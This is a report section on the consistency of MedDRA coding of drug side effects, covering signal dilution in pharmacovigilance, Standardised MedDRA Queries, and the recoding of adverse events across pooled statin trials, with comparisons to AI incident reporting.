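Schroll and colleagues searched three medical databases for research on coding adverse events in trials. Only one of the 12 studies and manuals they included, by Toneatti and colleagues (2006), measured agreement between coders. Two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 events from a trial, and they chose different preferred terms for 32 of them (12%). Higher up the hierarchy the difference was about 5%, so many of the mismatched terms were closely related.

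A medical committee then checked the codes. According to the review's abstract, 8% of all codes were inaccurate, but in the main text that figure covers only events the coders had found easy, and a table gives 13% for the whole set. In a larger sample of 1,640 events, about 10% of the codes were inaccurate.

Neither the 12% nor the 8% is a bad result. With thousands of terms to choose from, two coders would rarely agree by chance, so 88% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.87. Agreement was much lower in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot, but its reviewers were rating the severity of harm, which MedDRA coders don't have to judge.

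Newer studies give very different figures. Brajovic (2018) reports that an FDA expert reviewed 3,234 codes that PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients record their symptoms, had assigned to patients' own words. The expert agreed with about 97% of them. This is an easier test than the one in 2006, because a reviewer may accept a reasonable code even if they would have been unlikely to choose it themselves.

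Kralova, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Quality of MedDRA Coding in a Sample of COVID-19 Vaccine Medication Error*, also reviewed existing codes but found many more faults. They took 1,500 reports of mistakes in giving COVID-19 vaccines from the World Health Organization's database. For 518, the description was missing, unclear or otherwise unusable. Of the other 982, 499 (51%) had inadequate codes, but this includes wrong lowest level terms, which don't always make the preferred term wrong. The 27.5% with a wrong preferred term is the figure most comparable to those in the earlier studies.

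Many of the wrong terms were too vague. One coder had filed "Expired vaccine used" under "Vaccination error", although MedDRA has a lowest level term with exactly the reporter's words. A count of expired vaccines would miss that report. The study found problems in half of the 982 reports that the reviewers could assess, or a third of all 1,500. Garmann and colleagues later cited it incorrectly as finding problems in half of the 1,500.

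Garmann and colleagues' own study has the lowest agreement. Twenty-six of the 33 people who code drug safety reports for Norway's public sector each completed 11 tasks, and only 103 of their 286 answers (36%) matched the researchers' agreed standard. The researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous reports, apart from one easy task that everybody coded correctly, and they required the whole set of terms to match. The tasks needed about three terms on average, so a coder with an independent 80% chance of getting each term right would have matched the full answer on only about 55% of tasks.

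In one task, the researchers' answer may have been wrong. The report described a worsening of "low metabolism", and their answer included the term "hypometabolism". None of the 26 coders chose it, and 20 picked "hypothyroidism". They explained in interviews that the Norwegian expression for low metabolism, *lavt stoffskifte*, specifically means an underactive thyroid. All 26 answers count as mismatches, although most of the coders had probably understood the patient correctly.

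#### What coding rules can and cannot do

The ICH publishes a manual to make coding more consistent, with rules such as not inferring a diagnosis from symptoms. Under the 2011 edition, which Schroll and colleagues examined, coders were also to code "cut her own wrist" as a self-inflicted laceration unless the report stated that the purpose was suicide. Coders who follow this rule will agree with each other and will not invent an intention that nobody recorded, but Schroll and colleagues object that it makes suicide attempts much harder to find.

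### How splitting a reaction can hide it

Like the lists of invented court citations, databases of side effects lack a denominator, so analysts cannot calculate how often a drug causes a reaction. They look instead for a signal, a sign that reports of the reaction are unusually common for one drug compared with others. A standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = (a / n₁) / (c / n₂)

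Here a is the number of the drug's reports that name the reaction, n₁ is the drug's total number of reports, and c and n₂ are the same figures for all other drugs. The 95% interval comes from multiplying and dividing the PRR by

exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂))

Suppose 12 of a drug's 1,000 reports name a reaction, compared with 400 of the 100,000 reports for other drugs. The reaction appears in 1.2% of the drug's reports and 0.4% of the others, so the PRR is 3.0. An analyst would normally treat this as a signal only if the whole interval lies above 1. The table shows how coding affects that decision even when the patients' experiences stay the same.

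| How the reaction appears in the data | This drug | Other drugs | PRR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under one term | 12 | 400 | 3.0 | 1.7 to 5.3 |
| Under each of four near-synonyms, split evenly | 3 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.95 to 9.4 |
| Under the commonest of the four, if it takes three quarters | 9 | 300 | 3.0 | 1.6 to 5.8 |
| In a wide group with 20 and 2,000 unrelated reports | 32 | 2,400 | 1.3 | 0.95 to 1.9 |

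In the second row, the ratio is still 3.0 for every term, but three reports are too few to rule out chance. Four analysts, each looking at one term, would all miss the signal. This effect, called signal dilution, depends on how evenly the reports divide among the terms. If most coders use the same term, as in the third row, that term still gives a signal.

Dilution may delay a discovery rather than prevent it. If both databases grew by a third in the same proportions, each of the four terms would have four reports for the drug, and the interval would run from 1.1 to 8.1. For a drug that took three years to collect its first 1,000 reports, the delay would be about a year, during which doctors would keep prescribing it without a warning.

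Moving to MedDRA made it more likely that reports of the same side effect would be split across several codes. Schroll and colleagues describe a study that matched 315 WHO-ART terms to 943 preferred terms in MedDRA, an average of three each. In another study, researchers coded one trial with both COSTART and MedDRA. The MedDRA codes matched the original descriptions more often (90% against 62%), but there were 267 different codes instead of 169, and the ten most common side effects changed substantially. When a crosswalk lists three new terms for one old term, someone has to reread the original descriptions to decide which applies, as researchers later did for a large group of statin trials.

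Coders may also have several reasonable choices within MedDRA. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* (Marcilly, Douze and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of purpura (bleeding under the skin), which might appear as "purpuric rash", "rash hemorrhagic" or "allergic vascular purpura", among others. The choice can depend on the wording of the report and on whether the coder is a pharmacist or a doctor.

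This problem can affect analysts who work term by term. Hirai and Uesawa (2023), in *Analysis of Opioid-Related Adverse Events in Japan Using FAERS Database*, calculated a closely related measure, the reporting odds ratio, for opioids in the FDA's database. In the example above, it would be 3.02 rather than 3.0. They treated confusion, disorientation and delirium as separate reactions and kept only terms with more than 150,000 reports. Such a cut-off makes the ratios more stable but can exclude a reaction whose reports are split among several smaller terms.

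Splitting can also be deliberate. In a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, the results listed some suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability" and other cases as aggression or worsening depression. The trial's first conclusion was that the drug was "generally well tolerated". The FDA and independent experts later found that these terms covered suicidal behaviour. Schroll and colleagues write that the miscoding seemed intended to mislead.

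### Putting the terms back together

The obvious remedy is to count at a higher level of the hierarchy. If all four near-synonyms belong to the same high level term, adding their reports together restores the total of 12 and the original signal. Garmann and colleagues' data give an idea of how often this would work. When coders replaced a standard term with another, the substitute belonged to the same high level term in 66% of cases. In a further 24% it belonged to a different high level term but the same organ class, and in about 10% to a different organ class.

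Counting by organ class would therefore bring together nearly 90% of the mismatched terms, but it would also add many unrelated reports. In the last row of the table, the group contains all 12 relevant reports, along with unrelated ones that make up 2% of reports for every drug. The unrelated reports lower the ratio from 3.0 to 1.3, and the signal disappears again, this time because the category is too wide.

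Related terms are also sometimes far apart in the hierarchy. Schroll and colleagues regard "hepatic function abnormal" and "liver function test abnormal" as the same event, but MedDRA puts the first under liver disorders and the second under test results. A search for heart attacks has to include the blood test result "troponin T increased" as well as the diagnosis. Yet the group that contains heart attacks also contains "chest discomfort", which has many other causes. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* concludes that searching a single high level term, or any one broader category, is seldom reliable.

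For this reason, the MSSO and outside experts have drawn up Standardised MedDRA Queries (SMQs). Each is a list of preferred terms, from any part of the hierarchy, that may indicate a particular condition. The COVID-19 query, for example, has a narrow version for cases that are very likely to be relevant and a broad version that finds more cases but includes more false matches. Because the list exists before the analysis, analysts are also less tempted to try different groupings until one produces a signal.

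It is much less clear whether SMQs find signals earlier. O'Hare and colleagues cite an SMQ used to detect and assess blood clots after certain COVID-19 vaccines, but do not compare it with a search for individual terms. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* examined the terms that an SMQ for a group of lung diseases retrieved for five drugs. Only 34.5% to 41.8% of the terms, depending on the drug, explicitly named such a disease. The others included general terms such as "pulmonary toxicity".

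This result may mean that the SMQ found many real cases that a search for the disease by name would have missed, or that it added patients with other lung problems. Researchers would have to read the original reports to find out, as the paper calls for. Even a perfect list would not guarantee an earlier signal, since a search that doubles the number of true cases can still weaken the ratio if it adds enough unrelated reports.

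SMQs also have practical limits. Marcilly and colleagues write that there are too few to cover every question. Schroll and colleagues conclude that analysts rarely use the available grouping tools, but they rely on a survey published in 2006 that only 12 of 29 invited users answered. The lists change between versions. According to RegIntelHub, version 29.0 made 255 changes to preferred terms that affect existing SMQs, so the same query may retrieve different cases from an unchanged database after an upgrade. Analysts who compare two years need to run both searches under the same version.

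### The conditions for adoption

Thousands of organisations keep to one dictionary with the help of a legal duty to use it, a paid maintainer, numbered versions and written coding rules. AI incident reporting has some numbered versions and written coding rules, but very little paid maintenance or legal obligation to use a shared dictionary.

| Condition | MedDRA | AI incident reporting in late 2026 |
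|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to use the vocabulary | Yes, in the EU and Japan, and for commercial trials in the United States | No general duty; laws that require reports do not prescribe names for model failures |
| Paid maintainer | The MSSO, under ICH supervision | No equivalent; separate groups look after their own taxonomies |
| Version control | Two numbered releases a year and an agreed switch date | Partial; some registries keep permanent incident numbers, but labels from different versions can coexist |
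| Coding rules | One manual for all users | Separate codebooks for individual projects |

India's telecommunications standard comes closest to an official vocabulary, but it covers only one sector. MedDRA is also less likely to lapse than CSET's labels in the AI Incident Database were, because the MSSO has a continuing contract and subscription income.

Drug companies also stood to save money from a common dictionary, because they were paying to convert data between several. AI companies have no comparable expense, since a developer can publish a hallucination rate under its own definition and never has to convert it to anyone else's. Developers have little to gain from adopting common definitions unless regulators or large customers start asking for figures that use them.

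The ICH also made it easier for organisations with old records to switch. The first release of MedDRA included codes linking its terms to similar ones in COSTART, WHO-ART, J-ART and other dictionaries. The MSSO never updated these links and removed them in version 15.0, by which time most organisations had converted their data. An AI vocabulary could start the same way, with a crosswalk to the categories in existing taxonomies that closely match its own.

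## Recoding side effects across the statin trials

When a crosswalk is inadequate, researchers have to recode the original records. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, an academic group run from Oxford and Sydney, did this for nearly 1.2 million events reported in large trials of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol.

The group had pooled individual patients' records before, but only for heart attacks, strokes, cancers and deaths. Studies of routine health records had linked statins to muscle pain, impaired memory, depression and other complaints. Such studies can mislead, because people who take statins differ from people who don't. Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2016), in *Protocol for analyses of adverse event data from randomized controlled trials*, set out a plan to collect every side effect that the randomised trials had recorded. They requested dated records for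 each patient, blank copies of the forms staff used to record events, and details of the coding system from each trial.

### From 845 datasets to one structure

*Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* (2022) describes data from 28 trials with 181,973 participants, held in 845 datasets with 30,495 variables. Seventeen trials had coded their events mainly in MedDRA, though in different versions. Nine had used the International Classification of Diseases, one had used both, and one had no recognisable system. Most also contained some free text. The MedDRA codes were not always the original ones. The Scandinavian 4S trial published its results in 1994, five years before MedDRA's first public release, so someone had very probably recoded its events already.

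The team first moved the records into a common layout, the Study Data Tabulation Model, which some regulators require for trial data. It has 46 sections, called domains, for data such as medications and laboratory results. The team used 13 of them, with 121 variables in all. Six of the 13 domains could contain side effects, since muscle pain might be recorded as an adverse event in one trial but only as the reason a patient stopped taking the tablets in another.

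### How the team coded the events

The coders did not know which patients had received a statin. They worked in five steps:

1. A program looked for an exact match between the recorded term and one of MedDRA's lowest level terms. If it found none, it tried the broader groups.
2. For terms that still had no match, staff corrected spelling mistakes and word order.
3. Staff coded the remaining terms by hand, using a written guide based on MedDRA's own. Free text needed the most judgement.
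4. At least two people coded each event and settled any disagreement by discussion.
5. Two clinicians handled the terms that mattered most, such as those for muscle problems and diabetes. Clinicians also checked samples of the rest.

| Method | Events | Distinct terms |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 786,485 (66%) | 12,625 (28%) |
| By hand | 401,684 (34%) | 32,605 (72%) |

The program handled two thirds of the events but little more than a quarter of the distinct terms, because it matched the more common terms. Those terms covered an average of 62 events each, compared with 12 for terms that needed a person. The share matched automatically ranged from less than 5% to more than 90% across trials.

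Every event received a code, but 17,382 (1.5%) were assigned only to one of the broader groups. Some of these were already described in broad terms when the data arrived, because the owners of three trials' data feared that precise terms could identify a patient. MedDRA also had no easy way to add a custom code for a term without an obvious match. The other 98.5% received specific codes, but that figure does not measure how often the coders agreed.

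The team says only that the work needed "considerable staff resource". Six years, including the time spent obtaining the data, passed between the protocol and the description of the finished dataset.

### What the recoded records showed

Three later papers used the data but left out the five trials in which patients knew what they were taking, because a patient who expects side effects may report more of them. Of the remaining 23 trials, 19 compared a statin with a placebo.

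The table compares their main results with those of *Associations between statins and adverse events in primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Cai, Abel and colleagues, 2021), which pooled totals from published trial reports. A ratio above 1 means the problem was more common with a statin, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Most of Cai and colleagues' patients had no history of cardiovascular disease, whereas almost half of those in the 19 trials did, so recoding is not the only possible reason for a difference.

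| Side effect | Published totals (odds ratio) | Recoded records (rate ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle pain or weakness | 1.06 (1.01–1.13) | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) |
| Serious muscle damage | 0.88 (0.62–1.24) | 1.74 (1.11–2.74) |
| New diabetes | 1.01 (0.88–1.16) | 1.10 (1.04–1.16) with low- or moderate-intensity statins; 1.36 (1.25–1.48) with high-intensity ones |
| Abnormal liver tests | 1.33 (1.12–1.58) | 1.34 (1.23–1.45) |
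| Kidney problems | 1.14 (1.01–1.28) | 1.18 (1.04–1.33) for changes in the urine; no reliable increase in kidney injury |

#### Muscle symptoms

For muscle pain, the two methods give nearly the same result. Reith, Baigent and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms*, found no evidence that earlier estimates from published data had been seriously biased. The individual records also showed that the excess was largely confined to the first year, when the ratio was 1.07, compared with 0.99 afterwards. A published total for a five-year trial cannot show this. The first-year ratio also means that the statin caused only about one in 15 (0.07 / 1.07) of that year's muscle complaints among people taking it.

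The estimates for serious muscle damage have overlapping intervals and use different definitions, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The collaboration had planned to require a blood test showing more than ten times the normal limit of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. Fewer than 6.2% of muscle complaints came with a test result, so it instead counted any event coded as one of two muscle diseases. Cai and colleagues counted diagnoses and high test results.

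#### Diabetes

Published results on diabetes had long conflicted. *Statin diabetogenicity* reports that the JUPITER trial found more new cases with a statin (3.0% against 2.4%), while the WOSCOPS trial found a 30% reduction. *Impact of Statin Therapy on Diabetes Incidence* describes an early meta-analysis in which five trials gave a ratio of 1.13. Adding WOSCOPS lowered the ratio to 1.06, which was no longer statistically significant. WOSCOPS used a higher threshold for diagnosing diabetes, but it also differed in recruiting only men.

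*Effects of statin therapy on diagnoses of new-onset diabetes and worsening glycaemia* (Reith, Preiss and colleagues, 2024) used individual records to apply one rule to every trial. It counted a new case if the records contained a diabetes event, a new drug to lower blood sugar, two high glucose readings, or one high result for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. The 10% increase in new cases with low- and moderate-intensity statins is close to the 9% that an earlier meta-analysis obtained from the summary results of 13 trials. The records also showed that about 62% of the extra cases occurred in people whose blood sugar had already been in the top quarter.

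Applying the same rule for diabetes to every trial did not make the rates comparable, because participants who were not tested could not meet the blood-test criteria. In the high-intensity trials, 72% of participants without diabetes had at least one later HbA1c test, compared with 3% in the others. In the placebo groups, 3.5% a year developed diabetes in the high-intensity trials and 1.2% in the others. Leaving out cases identified only by blood tests made little difference to the ratios of statin to placebo rates.

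Statins caused about ten times as many extra cases in the high-intensity trials as in the lower-intensity ones (1.27% of participants a year, against 0.12%). Reith and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to testing, but their figures suggest a more even split between a higher placebo rate (2.9 times as high) and a larger proportional increase (36% against 10%, or 3.6 times as large).

#### The other side effects on the label

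The third paper, *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026), examined the remaining side effects listed in British product information for five statins. The researchers grouped 555 MedDRA preferred terms into 66 outcomes before they knew which patients had taken a statin. With 66 tests, about three would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they applied a stricter rule. Only four outcomes passed: two kinds of abnormal liver test, changes in the composition of urine, and swelling caused by fluid (oedema). Depression, memory loss and sleep disturbance did not pass.

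The evidence is strongest for the liver tests, because more intensive treatment raised the risk further. The same comparison showed no reliable increase in urine changes or oedema, so statins may not cause either.

One of the liver outcomes also illustrates signal dilution. Abnormal results for two enzymes had ratios of 1.18 (0.86–1.62) and 1.21 (0.95–1.55), so chance could explain either. Combining them with non-specific abnormal results gave a ratio of 1.26 (1.12–1.41), though the non-specific results would have given a signal on their own.

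### When a review has only published totals

The recoding was possible because the trials had kept a separate record for each event, often for two decades or more. The team could apply a 2017 version of MedDRA to a complaint from the early 1990s, then regroup the codes for each new question. Reviewers who have only published totals can rename a category but can't reclassify the events counted in it.

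Cai and colleagues' result for kidney problems combines four trials that reported protein in the urine with four that reported unspecified kidney disorders. Their result for eye conditions (1.23) combines cataracts, poor eyesight, inflammation and unspecified disorders, and depends mainly on the cataracts reported in one trial. I² was 0% for both results, so it did not show that the definitions were mixed. The collaboration could separate the kidney events and found an excess of protein in the urine, but not of acute kidney injury. Its 2026 paper does not settle the question of cataracts because it covers only effects named on the drugs' labels.

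Hong, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, also had to work from published reports. The treatment leaves a piece of surgical thread under the skin. They reviewed 90 randomised trials and mapped the reported side effects to MedDRA preferred terms, with good agreement between two reviewers (Cohen's kappa = 0.87). This dealt with differences in naming by letting them count, for example, "induration" in one trial and "nodule" in another as the same kind of reaction.

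However, the mapping could not supply details missing from the reports. For 15 of the 118 patients with treatment-related side effects, the reports gave too little information to grade severity, and for 56 they gave no duration. Some trials reported "syncope" (fainting) without documenting any loss of consciousness, so a reviewer cannot tell whether those patients fainted.

The missing detail may also affect the review's conclusions. One trial counted mild pain that disappeared within 15 minutes. The risk ratio against a sham procedure was 1.15 (0.83–1.60) with that trial and 1.50 (1.23–1.83) without it. The size of the change is uncertain because the published counts are inconsistent. Removing the trial lowers the acupuncture groups' totals by 49 affected patients but only 34 participants. With individual records, Hong and colleagues could have set a minimum duration and applied it to every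 trial.

### What recoding could not repair

Recoding side effects cannot correct for differences in how the trials asked patients about them. In the first year, the share of participants who reported muscle pain or weakness ranged from 1.0% in one trial to 60.5% in another, largely because some trials asked about symptoms much more actively.

This matters much less for the ratios, because each trial asked its statin and placebo groups the same questions. Reith and colleagues still expected ratios closer to 1 in trials with very high reporting rates, since more of the reports in those trials would be unrelated aches. They found no such pattern, and their only explanation was that the data may have been too limited to show it.

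Some side effects were not recorded, because four of the 19 placebo-controlled trials, with 38% of the participants, collected mainly serious events. Three of these four also collected selected milder ones. The missing data affect the statin and placebo groups equally, so they should not create a false difference, but they make a small increase in a mild complaint harder to detect. The records also did not show how severe the oedema was, and they were too inconsistent to establish whether the four significant side effects had led patients to stop treatment.

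Few fields could repeat the project. It depended on large trials that had followed patients for years, on companies and universities that agreed to share their files, and on long-term funding from two governments and a heart charity. Staff then had to code more than 400,000 events by hand. Software may reduce that work. In 2022 the team noted that no self-learning software for MedDRA coding was available, but language models have since labelled thousands of AI incidents from their source documents. Such software would not shorten the time needed to obtain the records.
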